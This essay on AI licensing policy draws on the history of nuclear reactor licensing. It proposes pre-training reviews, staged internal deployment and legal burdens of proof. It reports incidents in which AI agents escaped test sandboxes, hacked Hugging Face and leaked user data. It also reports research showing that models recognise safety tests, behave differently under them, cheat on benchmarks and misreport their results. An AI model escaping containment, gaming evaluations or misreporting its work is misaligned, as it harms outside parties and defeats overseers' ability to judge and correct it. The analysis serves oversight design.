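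A federal executive order of June 2026 created a process for checking models before release, which Khan describes as voluntary. In practice, it may be stricter than the order's text. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An informal approval can be nearly as powerful as a legal one, as utilities found with the NRC staff's guidance, and it is harder to challenge.

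Developers have also set up stages of their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides its safeguards among research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in the fall because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026). This is slight evidence against the view that nobody will stop a product after paying to develop it, though the company chose the tests and could change its mind.

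Anthropic has tried something like a first review. According to Amodei's account, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company concluded that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it delayed the start of training by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Alignment here means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.) Unlike the builders of Fermi 1, Anthropic chose to spend a few weeks looking for the missing answers before starting.

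Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, under another voluntary rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Lifland expects this wait to matter more than the training delay if the company keeps it up. In his group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

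These measures place some burden on Anthropic, but no regulator can enforce them. Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company can put the public at risk.

Whether Congress will act is uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes one professor of public affairs who expects the president to veto anything they pass, and another who thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

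Britain has no such system either. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists what it sees as missing from the country's rules, including controls on training and internal deployment, safety evidence before release, and a power to stop a model.

### What people borrow from nuclear regulation

Politicians and commentators often mention nuclear power when they talk about regulating AI, but few of them mean two-step licensing.

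In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, which opens with the NRC, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) recommends an agency with several members, preferably five, and as much independence from political pressure as the Constitution allows. It would investigate companies, demand reports, write rules, impose penalties and issue emergency orders. Sunstein writes that it might also license models, but adds, "This is not clear." The agency could use its other powers without approving models in advance.

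The AEC's conflict of interest supports his point about independence. The bills in Congress would risk a milder version of the same conflict by putting the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business.

David Robinson wants AI companies to adopt a safety culture. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he resigned, and he explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* in October. According to Constantin, Robinson argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this was no longer good enough. He thinks AI companies should learn from nuclear plants to build in layers of backup and plan slowly and carefully, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster.

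A license cannot easily provide this, as the troubles at Zimmer and Midland suggest. But a regulator could examine a developer's management before the developer trains a model, much as Altman and colleagues wanted the NRC to do before construction.

The unsigned *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows two other practices. It proposes that federal agencies sort AI models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, much as the Department of Energy classifies nuclear hazards. It also proposes placing federal examiners inside the leading companies, as the government does at nuclear plants and large banks, to review safeguards while the companies build their models. It does not call for a license before training or use.

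Of these borrowed ideas, resident examiners have the most direct support from reactor history, because NRC inspectors and investigators found the problems at Byron and Zimmer well before anyone ruled on a license. Amodei's embedded evaluators would do a similar job.

In June, Amodei wrote that AI should have a regulator like the FAA for now, because the technology resembled cars, airplanes and drugs. He added that the most powerful systems might soon be more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into weapons, and would then need stricter measures. His nuclear comparison concerns the control of dangerous material, which has little to do with deciding when a utility may build or run a plant.

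Of these authors, Belfield is the main one to take the two-step form from nuclear power, but he relies on it only for the idea of a safety case at each stage. *Certified Safe* describes the two steps most clearly, but takes them from aviation.

### Would such a regulator stifle AI?

Representative Ro Khanna of California has also cited nuclear regulation in a proposal for AI. Blake Scholl, founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, objected that the NRC had stifled the nuclear industry. This is a serious objection to copying the agency, because the United States has finished very few reactors since the 1980s.

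One reply is that the costs came largely from rules that changed during construction, poor management and weak demand, and much less from having two licenses. Requiring approval in advance also does not have to destroy an industry. The FAA must approve an aircraft design before it can go into service, and commercial aviation has still grown into a huge industry with an excellent safety record. The requirement has probably made new aircraft slower and more expensive to develop.

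The rules would also apply to very few companies. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States, and Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt nearly every startup. But Khan warns that a mandatory evaluation could impose a cost on a small company just as it tries to join the leaders. Whether the rules protect competition or entrench the largest companies would depend on where the threshold is set and who pays for the tests.

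The objection is stronger on speed. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The NRC's fastest recent construction permit, for Clinch River, took 14 months. If an AI regulator took that long to review each model and developers could do nothing useful in the meantime, the US could lose its entire lead during a single review.

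A rule that delayed every US company equally would not change their relative positions, but it would not bind developers in China. Amodei proposes slowing China down with export controls on chips and better protection against theft. Lifland doubts that this would provide enough time. He thinks making very powerful AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so a long enough slowdown would probably require an agreement with China.

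Shorter reviews need a regulator with enough capable staff. Khan notes that one House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and she expects the hardest part would be hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them far more. The regulator could also save time by starting early. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator work out the tests while the developer is still training the model, so that most of the preparation is done before the model is ready for release.

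## Which licensing procedures could be used for AI

Reactor licensing consists of separate procedures, and Congress could adopt only some of them in a law on AI. Five look useful. A regulator could set up parts of each one now, though some depend on ways of measuring risk that exist for reactors but not yet for AI.

### A lower standard of proof before training

A construction permit can leave named safety questions open until the plant is finished. Under the rule reproduced by FindLaw, the regulator can also require regular reports on the company's research. Under NRC guidance, the preliminary report must set out the main safety criteria and the design limits that follow from them, so the company commits to what the plant must achieve before it knows exactly how to achieve it.

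An AI developer could do much the same. Its preliminary safety case would state limits for the finished model, for example that customers cannot get its help in making a pathogen. It would also forecast the model's abilities, list the open safety questions, and give a research plan and a date for answering each one. *Certified Safe* suggests estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints during training to see how predictable its progress is. If the forecast proved wrong at the early checkpoints, the regulator would have good reason to distrust the rest of it.

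The lower standard should not apply to security, because nobody can recall a stolen model and a thief could take one during training. Security is the closest AI equivalent to a reactor's site, which gets full scrutiny at the start. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organization RAND, and wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A regulator could require full proof of security before training while accepting a forecast of the model's behavior.

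Developers already plan their training runs and assess the risks, so a regulator could start asking for their plans and risk assessments now. The research deadline is harder to copy, because a reactor company has years between its two licenses to finish the research, whereas Belfield notes that training the most capable models takes months. Some questions, such as whether a model is hiding its aims from testers, could easily take longer than that to answer. The law would have to keep the model out of use until someone answers them.

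### Who has to prove what

Under the NRC's *Burden of proof* rule, the applicant in a hearing has to prove its case unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. If the evidence is too weak to settle the matter, the applicant gets no license. The licensing board based its first ruling at Byron on this principle.

The more often the evidence is unclear, the more it matters who has the burden of proof. Suppose the law requires 95 percent confidence from whoever has that burden, and a regulator is 70 percent sure that a new model is safe. The model stays out of use if the developer has to prove it safe, but the developer can release it if the regulator has to prove it dangerous. The burden of proof decides every case in which the regulator is between 5 and 95 percent sure that a model is safe, which could be most cases because the technology is so new.

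Requiring proof of safety does little good if the regulator has no time to check it. *Certified Safe* gives an example from drug regulation. In 1937, a liquid medicine containing a chemical used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people in the United States, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. But it gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject a drug. In 1962, after another drug caused birth defects, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials.

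An AI law could easily put the burden of proof on the developer, and doing so would require few new technical methods. The law should also give the regulator a deadline, because otherwise an overcautious or understaffed agency could block a company by doing nothing. If the agency missed the deadline, a court could order it to decide, which would be safer than approving the model automatically. The main obstacle is constitutional, because courts often require the government to justify refusing a license that affects speech.

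### Tests and pass marks agreed in advance

Under a combined license, a company knows before construction which tests the finished plant must pass. An AI developer would benefit from the same certainty before it spent billions of dollars on training. The regulator would also find it harder to add requirements at the end, or to lower its standards because the developer had already spent so much.

AI tests go out of date quickly. *Certified Safe* traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. No model trained before 2020 did much better than guessing, which scores 25 percent. By 2024 the best model scored 90 percent, about the same as human experts answering questions in their own fields. If a regulator had treated 60 percent as a warning sign in 2020, it would soon have had to stop every new frontier model or abandon the test.

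The NRC's rules also become outdated, though more slowly than tests for AI. According to Patel, the agency's July 2026 proposal would let applicants offer alternatives to fixed limits on temperature, pressure, radiation dose and similar measures, because those limits reflect what people knew when they wrote the rules. An AI regulator could similarly let a better test of the same danger replace an old one without reopening the rest of the license.

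Licensing could start with the dangers that developers already test for. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how AI regulation might fare in court, calls the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic "incomplete but ready templates" for deciding which risks to target. A regulator could write usable tests for hacking or biological weapons now, if people can trust the results. But a license that depended entirely on a complete list of dangers would be premature, because a regulator could not write such a list now.

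### Changes during training

Builders rarely finish a reactor exactly as they planned it, so the NRC has to decide which changes need its approval. At operating plants, a rule called 50.59 lets owners make many changes without its approval if the changes increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident no more than minimally. Patel reports that the July proposal would let owners show this with numerical estimates, such as the expected frequency of core damage. The proposal would also loosen control over some parts of certified designs, because applicants had put more detail than necessary in the most protected category.

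AI developers may adjust a training run many times, for example by removing bad data or restarting from an earlier version. Asking permission each time would be even more wasteful than the amendments at Vogtle that only edited a bibliography. A workable rule might have the developer:

- record every change, so that reviewers can inspect the log;
- notify the regulator if a checkpoint result departs sharply from the forecast, or if the run will use, say, 25 percent more computing power than planned;
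- get approval before weakening security or giving the model new access, for instance to the internet or to the code that trains it.

Computing power is the easiest of these to check from outside. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data center. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be being used for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the developer's work stays secret.

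A regulator could adopt triggers like these now, but not yet the risk-based part of 50.59, because nobody has an AI equivalent of core damage frequency. Without one, deciding whether a new batch of training data causes a "minimal" increase in risk would be largely guesswork.

Change control also has to cover changes the regulator demands. An AI regulator could usually be required to weigh costs against benefits before making a developer repeat part of the training, as under the NRC's backfit rule. But it should be freer to add tests, because running another test on a half-trained model costs far less than moving pipes in a half-built reactor.

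### Low power and internal deployment

While a hearing is holding up an operating license, the applicant can ask to run the reactor at low power. Section 50.57(c), in eCFR's *Issuance of operating license*, allows testing at up to 1 percent of full power and further operation short of full power. Opponents can still be heard on any objection relevant to the activity. By the 1980s the NRC was issuing low-power licenses for up to 5 percent. LegalFix's *Temporary operating license* contains a separate provision that also limits the first temporary license to 5 percent and lets the owner petition again afterwards.

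The NRC considered low-power operation much safer than full-power operation. Stello, the agency's executive director for operations, explained why in *Final Rule on Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements* (1988). At 5 percent power, a reactor builds up about one-twentieth as much of the radioactive material that matters most to public health, and even less if it runs for only a few weeks. Ten hours after a serious loss of coolant, a typical reactor would need less than 10 gallons of water a minute to stay cool. Even in the worst case, there would be at least ten hours to protect people nearby.

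The draft rule that Stello sent to the commissioners therefore no longer required a prompt public warning system to be in place before low-power testing began. But the owner still needed most of the safety systems, and all of the protection against sabotage and terrorism, required at full power.

A regulator could divide the requirements for AI in a similar way. Before any internal deployment, the developer would need full protection against theft and reliable controls on what the model could access. The developer could finish the safeguards against customer misuse later, because the model would have no customers yet. The first permission might allow only tests on isolated computers. The next might allow ordinary office work with a limited number of copies and close monitoring. Permission to use the model for research on future models should probably come last, since that research could make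 those models more dangerous too.

Public commenters on the NRC's rule raised problems that would also affect AI. Some objected that the operators would be inexperienced and the plant might have undiscovered defects. Stello conceded both points but thought the reduced hazard at low power outweighed them. Others noted that the Chernobyl reactor was at low power when its accident began. Stello replied that the reactor had built up far more radioactive material by running at full power beforehand, and that US reactors could not surge in power the way it did.

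That reply would be much weaker for AI, because a model has all its abilities from the first day of internal deployment and the limits on its use depend on the controls around it. If the model got past those controls, or an employee gave it too much access, its use could quickly become unrestricted.

Partial permission can also be expensive to reverse. According to the NRC, dismantling and decontaminating Shoreham, which had run only briefly at low power, took from June 1992 to August 1994. At Seabrook, the commissioners made low-power operation conditional on arrangements for a decommissioning fund, according to the opponents' *Interveners' Motion for a Stay of Low Power Operation* (1989). A regulator could likewise require an AI developer to show, before internal deployment, that it could withdraw the model and then check or rebuild any software the model had changed.

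Developers already restrict the internal use of some models, so in that sense they could follow this procedure now, but a regulator would have trouble checking that they did. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators cannot reliably find out which models a company uses internally, what these models can do, or whether employees follow the stated safety rules. Drug companies, by contrast, must give the FDA their trial plans and results before and during testing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most of the cases it examined, "deploy" could cover more than public release. A new law should say explicitly that it covers internal deployment.

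### One training run under both systems

Suppose a developer plans a $2 billion training run that will take five months. It forecasts that the model will probably be able to complete software projects that take a skilled person two weeks, and that there is a 20 percent chance the model will be able to break into well-defended networks without help. The developer does not yet know whether the model's safety training will survive attempts to undo it, or whether the company's monitoring would catch the model misusing its access.

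| | Two steps | Combined license |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer files before training | The forecast, a security plan, and experiments to answer the two open questions | A security plan and 40 tests with pass marks, including tests for both questions |
| First review | January–February | January–April |
| Training | March–July | May–September |
| After training | The developer returns with its results, and the regulator reviews the whole case in August–September | The developer runs the tests and the regulator checks them in three weeks |
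| Earliest release | Start of October | Late October |
| Total time for a similar model later | Nine months | Under seven months, if updating the tests takes one month |

With these invented numbers, the combined license is slower for the first model because the developer and the regulator need four months to agree on the tests. It is faster for later models once they can reuse most of those tests. The developer can also tell investors before training exactly which tests the model has to pass.

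Suppose the finished model turns out to be extremely good at talking people into breaking rules, an ability nobody had listed as a danger. In a role-playing exercise, it persuades 30 out of 100 employees to give it a password.

Under two-step licensing, the developer has to show that the whole model is safe, so this result counts even though the forecast never mentioned it. The regulator can withhold permission until the developer retrains the model or finds a way to contain the problem. It might allow internal use by a few employees who have no valuable passwords. The $2 billion already spent would create pressure to approve, as spending on finished reactors did, but the regulator could resist just by not issuing the license.

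Under a combined license, the model could pass all 40 tests. If the law copied Part 52 closely, the regulator would decide in its final finding only whether the model had met the agreed criteria, none of which covers persuasion. To stop the model, the regulator would have to issue a separate order on the ground that adequate protection required it. An outsider who knew about the problem could petition for such an order but would have no right to a hearing. The regulator would have about three weeks to learn of the ability, collect evidence and issue the order before the model went into use.

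Both systems depend on someone looking for dangers that were not listed in advance. Testers have more reason to do this under a broad second review, because a fixed list encourages everyone to focus on completing it.

The best arrangement is probably to combine agreed tests with a short, open-ended review by the regulator. Passing a test would settle the issue it covered, and the review would deal with anything new. A developer that discovered a danger the tests didn't cover would have to report it, and its permission would be suspended until the regulator decided what to do. The NRC's 1988 draft of Part 52 similarly offered a hearing on significant new evidence. Developers would lose some certainty but could still plan around most of the requirements.

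### Can the government require a license?

Reactor licensing is based on federal control of nuclear materials and the facilities that use them. AI developers, by contrast, can buy and run their computers without a federal license, and much of their models' output is text.

Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could license AI models. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance.

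Even a new law would face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. As of September 2025, the Supreme Court had not decided whether software or language model output counts as speech. Mark and Scher, writing that month, support this kind of regulation but advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI strong protection.

The argument that a license restricts speech starts with *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program in which a district court treated source code as protected speech. People read and discuss source code, and Mark and Scher think the algorithms used to train models would probably get the same protection. They also expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model, partly because the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. If they are right, a government that decides which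 models people may use would also be restricting how they speak and what they read.

On the other side, a model's weights are billions or trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody reads them as an argument. The appeals court in *Bernstein* refused to treat machine-readable object code as speech, and Mark and Scher think courts would see weights the same way. Courts have also often allowed the government to regulate what software does. In 2008, for example, a federal court upheld the indictment of an engineer for illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, despite the defense that code is speech.

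If a court found that the license affected speech, the parties would next dispute whether the license regulated the content of that speech. A law that singles out certain topics must pass "strict scrutiny", which requires it to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest. A content-neutral law faces an easier test. The government could argue that safety tests check for dangerous conduct, such as a model seeking power or deceiving its operators, regardless of the opinions in its output. A developer could answer that a test for bioweapon instructions is plainly about the content of text. It could add that safety training can unintentionally change a model's output on other subjects, including politics.

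The government could still win under strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this precedent would help a regulator concerned about biological weapons more than one concerned about loss of control, which some judges may find too speculative.

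Reactor licensing conflicts with free-speech law most over the burden of proof. An NRC applicant has to justify approval, whereas courts normally require the government to justify refusing a license to speak. Because such a license restricts speech before it happens, it is a form of "prior restraint", and courts normally also require clear standards, a prompt decision and access to judicial review. Courts do not insist on these safeguards for content-neutral rules about the time, place and manner of speech, so the government would have a strong incentive to make its licensing tests content-neutral.

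Congress could reduce the conflict by dividing the burden of proof between the developer and the regulator. The developer would have to provide complete evidence and cooperate with testing, and an incomplete application would not proceed. Once the application was complete, the regulator would have to give specific reasons for refusing release. This would be weaker than the NRC's rule, because a model might be approved even if the evidence was evenly balanced.

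The reactor rule seems easier to defend before release. Mark and Scher say that computer hardware falls outside the First Amendment, and a license to train is largely a limit on using hardware. Opponents could reply that a limit on printing presses also restricts speech. The free-speech argument looks even weaker against limits on internal deployment, because a company that uses its own model to write code or run experiments is not publishing anything. The developer might therefore keep the full burden of proof before training and internal deployment, and the government might take on more of it at release.

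The law should also specify that permission to train gives a developer no right to deploy. Mark and Scher think the risk from due-process claims is small, but they advise regulators to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when. The builders of Fermi 1 had to accept a similar condition when they began work at their own risk.

### The staff and access a reviewer would need

The regulator's workload depends heavily on how often developers have to apply. In 2024 Belfield expected only a few companies to carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year each. If five developers each trained two models a year, and every model needed two reviews that each occupied 15 people for two months, the regulator would need the equivalent of 50 full-time reviewers. If each developer submitted a new model every month, it would need 300. Good rules on changes would reduce the workload, because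 a small update to an approved model should not need a full review.

The reviewers would need expertise in fields including machine learning, computer security and biology. Some of them would also need to be able to judge whether a company was competent to manage the project, which the NRC often failed to do before construction in the 1970s. According to Patel, the NRC's chairman has acknowledged that the benefits of the agency's new rules will depend on its staff's skills. An AI regulator would have to build those skills from a much lower starting point. It could also use a committee of outside experts, like the one that advised on Fermi 1, as long as it published the committee's advice.

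Besides the version that customers will use, reviewers would need checkpoints from the training run, a version without the usual safeguards, the change log, and records of what the model did during internal deployment. Belfield thinks independent testers may also need the model's weights.

AI licensing would have to be fast for legal as well as commercial reasons, because a licensing system that affects speech has to produce prompt decisions. The NRC's contested hearings would be too slow for AI even after its latest reform. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that most should now take about a year, with a target of six months for the simplest. They will start as soon as practicable after the NRC accepts an issue, without waiting for staff to finish their technical review. An AI regulator could copy the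 early start, but even six months is too long when competing models may be only a few months apart. Most of the public argument would have to take place earlier, over the standards and tests that apply to every developer.

The regulator would also become a target for spies, since it would know the weaknesses of every leading model. *Certified Safe* recommends strict information security and checks on the regulator's staff. Reviewers could do the most sensitive work at the developer's offices, as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants, so the government would not have to keep another copy of the weights that someone could steal.

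## Where AI differs from a reactor

The NRC can leave many safety questions open until a reactor is nearly finished, because a reactor without fuel cannot release radiation. An AI regulator could not safely copy this timetable, because a model can cause harm before its developer releases it, as events at OpenAI in 2026 showed.

### Harm before release

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began during OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind that the company has found from its models, and attributes it mainly to a research model kept for internal use. When the news broke, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026) described this model as "yet to be released". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident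 and the road ahead* (2026) later explained that the company had never intended to release it.

A law requiring approval before release would therefore never have applied to the model that did most of the damage. The federal executive order of June 2026 has the same gap, because it asks companies to share products for evaluation before a wider release. Europe's rules may not cover the model either (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

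In May, agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) reached the internet without permission. One team at OpenAI noticed late that month, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize what it meant, and testing resumed. On July 11 and 12, agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate and start shutting the tests down. It then isolated the research model's weights and paused some of its training while improving security.

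OpenAI announced new controls in August, but they did not stop an agent from reaching a public chatbot on September 20 during a test that should have kept it off the internet. This was the first such case OpenAI had disclosed since announcing the controls (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The company stopped training its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months. It expects to have to pause again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

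Many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI's findings partly support them. The company had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI found that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face. The damage from the break-in was limited, since the agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face but none belonging to OpenAI's customers. However, Kahn reports that agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users in other incidents.

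Better security helps only if a company has it in place before testing begins, so the experts' point supports an earlier review. Moving the second review from release to internal deployment would cover models that a company never sells. But it would not have prevented the July break-in, because the agents escaped during training and testing, which a developer must do before it has any results to submit.

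The NRC avoids this problem by granting a license before the tests that need fuel, and it can limit those tests to low power. For AI, the first review would have to approve the isolation and monitoring used during training and testing. The second review could then come before internal deployment, which might be restricted at first.

A reactor regulator can also see when the danger begins, which is when the fuel is loaded. AI training has no comparable step, and dangerous abilities may build up gradually. OpenAI has since set its own workable threshold, requiring monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during an evaluation or during reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at a task). A law could similarly require strict containment based on a model's ability combined with its access to tools.

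Handing the tests to a government laboratory would not remove the danger. The British government's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after agents took sustained action against real people, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). After tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, it could resume most of its testing by October. The US government ran the experiment that melted part of the EBR-I reactor's core, but it did so at a remote site in Idaho, whereas an agent with an internet connection can reach people anywhere.

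### Models that recognize a test

Engineers can use physics to predict much of what a reactor test will show, but AI developers have no theory that predicts a new model's abilities nearly as well. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that capabilities had "grown faster than we expected". A pump also performs the same way whether or not it is being inspected, while a model may detect that it is being tested, or infer what the test measures, and then act differently.

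In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to things like warnings or restrictions during long tasks. They compared decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

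The researchers then changed what they told the models. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated had no significant effect on the scores. Stating the test's purpose moved the scores substantially, in one direction when the statement was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

Suppose a license requires a model to respond safely in 95 percent of test cases. A model that scores 93 percent in the test but would score 97 percent in use fails, although it is safe enough. A model that would score only 93 percent in use can still pass if it infers what the examiners are looking for and scores 97 percent in the test. The test score then partly measures how well each model infers the purpose of the test.

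AI test results cannot be corrected by a fixed amount, as readings from a gauge that is always four points low can be, because the error differs between models and changes with how a model interprets the test. A developer can measure the error only by comparing test results with records of real use, which do not exist until the model is in use. It therefore seems best to treat a passing result as provisional and check it against records from restricted internal deployment, much as Commonwealth Edison rechecked the work of its contractors' inspectors at Byron.

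The six OpenAI models looked worse in tests than they were, which is less dangerous than looking better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides weaker evidence that a model can also look better than it is. On one task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. The rate fell to 7 percent after peralice added a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. If the law had allowed a cheating rate of up to 10 percent, Fable 5.2 would have passed only with the added sentence.

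The researcher calls this work very tentative, and few real tests would include such a plain statement that they are tests. The result may still be compatible with the finding that telling a model about an evaluation changes little, because the added sentence also hinted at what the test measured.

Even a low cheating rate needs checking by hand. On a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely that peralice first assumed the cases the grading software flagged were mistakes. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers used in its own solutions.

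The ability to recognize safety tests is also spreading quickly among models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition to nearly the level of US models within a few months. A test that works when a regulator approves training might stop working before the model is finished.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that, to deal with models that can recognize tests, outside evaluators need deeper access, including the ability to examine and alter a model's internal processes during a test. Such access could reveal that a model recognizes a test even when its written reasoning never mentions it. The methods are still being developed, but a law could guarantee reviewers the access now.

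### Copies and changes after approval

A reactor stays on one site, and its owner can make only limited changes without the NRC's approval. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model, rewrite their instructions and connect them to new tools, often without changing the weights.

These changes can greatly affect a model's behavior. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during hacking evaluations. Running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. If a model compromised systems in 1 of every 10,000 tasks with the usual set-up, the same weights might do so in 1 of every 100 without it.

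A regulator that approved only the weights would ignore much of what keeps the model safe. A reactor's operating license covers the cooling system and operating limits as well as the core. An AI license would similarly have to cover the model's instructions, monitoring and tools, and a major change to any of them would need another review.

The number of copies matters too. Kahn reports that thousands of agents got out of their test environment in July and that hundreds took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they shared discoveries and continued each other's work, which made the group more capable than any single agent. Some agents refused to take part. But if one copy in a thousand were inclined to start an attack, 5,000 copies would include about five such copies, and others might follow. A test of a single copy could easily miss this risk.

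Reactors can also share a fault, as the early boiling water reactors did with their weak steam chambers, but each plant then needs its own repair. A model that runs on its developer's own computers is much easier to fix, because the developer can correct or withdraw every copy from one place.

This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, and anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards. Publishing the weights should therefore require a separate and stricter approval than offering the model through the developer's own service.

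### Eighteen months is too long

The NRC reviewed the Long Mott construction permit from May 2025 to November 2026. In about the last four months of that review, OpenAI went from testing GPT-5.6 Sol to preparing to launch Astra, its next major model, and then shelved a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, in early November.

Suppose a developer finishes a better model every three months and each review takes 18 months. By the time the regulator approved the first model, the developer would have finished six more. If the law required approval only for release, the public would be using an old model while the developer used much more capable ones internally. If the law also required approval for internal use, the six newer models would be waiting for approval.

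An AI review could skip much of the work that slows a reactor review, such as studying a site's geology and water supply. AI tests are also quicker to repeat. Evaluators can run the same test on a model thousands of times, but nobody can repeatedly melt a full-size reactor core as a test. peralice published results on Fable 5.2 within days of its release, although the expense limited the experiment to one change in wording.

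Developers have also shown that they can pause work. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold in late August. A review of several weeks therefore looks feasible, at least for a model that differs substantially from its predecessor, though small updates would need a faster review.

Even a fast licensing decision would be too slow once a model starts causing harm. In July, OpenAI's security alert came eight days after agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

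When something goes wrong at a reactor, regulators also leave the immediate response to the plant's operators, such as those who shut down Fermi 1. A reactor license can require instruments and trained operators in advance, and an AI license could require live monitoring and staff with the authority to stop a run.

### Operating experience, now and in 1956

When the NRC reviews a water-cooled reactor today, it can draw on decades of records from similar plants. An AI regulator would have nothing comparable, which might suggest that people should learn more about AI before trying to license it.

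But the AEC did not have those records either when it let construction of Fermi 1 begin in 1956, and the two-step process allowed it to make a limited decision without them. Lack of experience is therefore a weak argument against having two reviews, but a good reason not to rely heavily on the first.

An AI regulator would start with more evidence of some kinds. OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of incidents, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the July break-in. But much of this information depends on the companies' cooperation. Chen told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no shared framework with explicit standards for disclosure. OpenAI has promised to publish the simplest cases within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it can delay the details for legal or security reasons. Congress could require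 fuller reports, as some states already do for serious incidents, before designing a licensing system.

The AEC had better theory for reactors than exists for AI models, so Hans Bethe could argue that low-power tests of Fermi 1 would give early warning of an instability. Nobody can show that an AI model's first serious misbehavior will always be mild enough to serve as a warning, although OpenAI calls the July break-in a "warning shot".

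Experience with reactors also stays useful for longer. Uranium and water behave as they did in 1956, so engineers can still learn about a new plant from an accident at an old one. In AI, a finding may be out of date within a week. For example, peralice wrote that models often kept cheating even when it was obvious that they were in a test, and four days later the behavior of a new model, Fable 5.2, contradicted this. A regulator could still learn lasting lessons about how companies manage security and respond to warnings, since people and organizations change more slowly than models.

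### Nuclear weapons and nuclear power plants

Critics of nuclear analogies for AI often have weapons in mind. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) writes that the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to have prevailed over dozens of others in government, policy debates and the media. She thinks analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of it: command and control, safety, and the idea of a new Manhattan Project.

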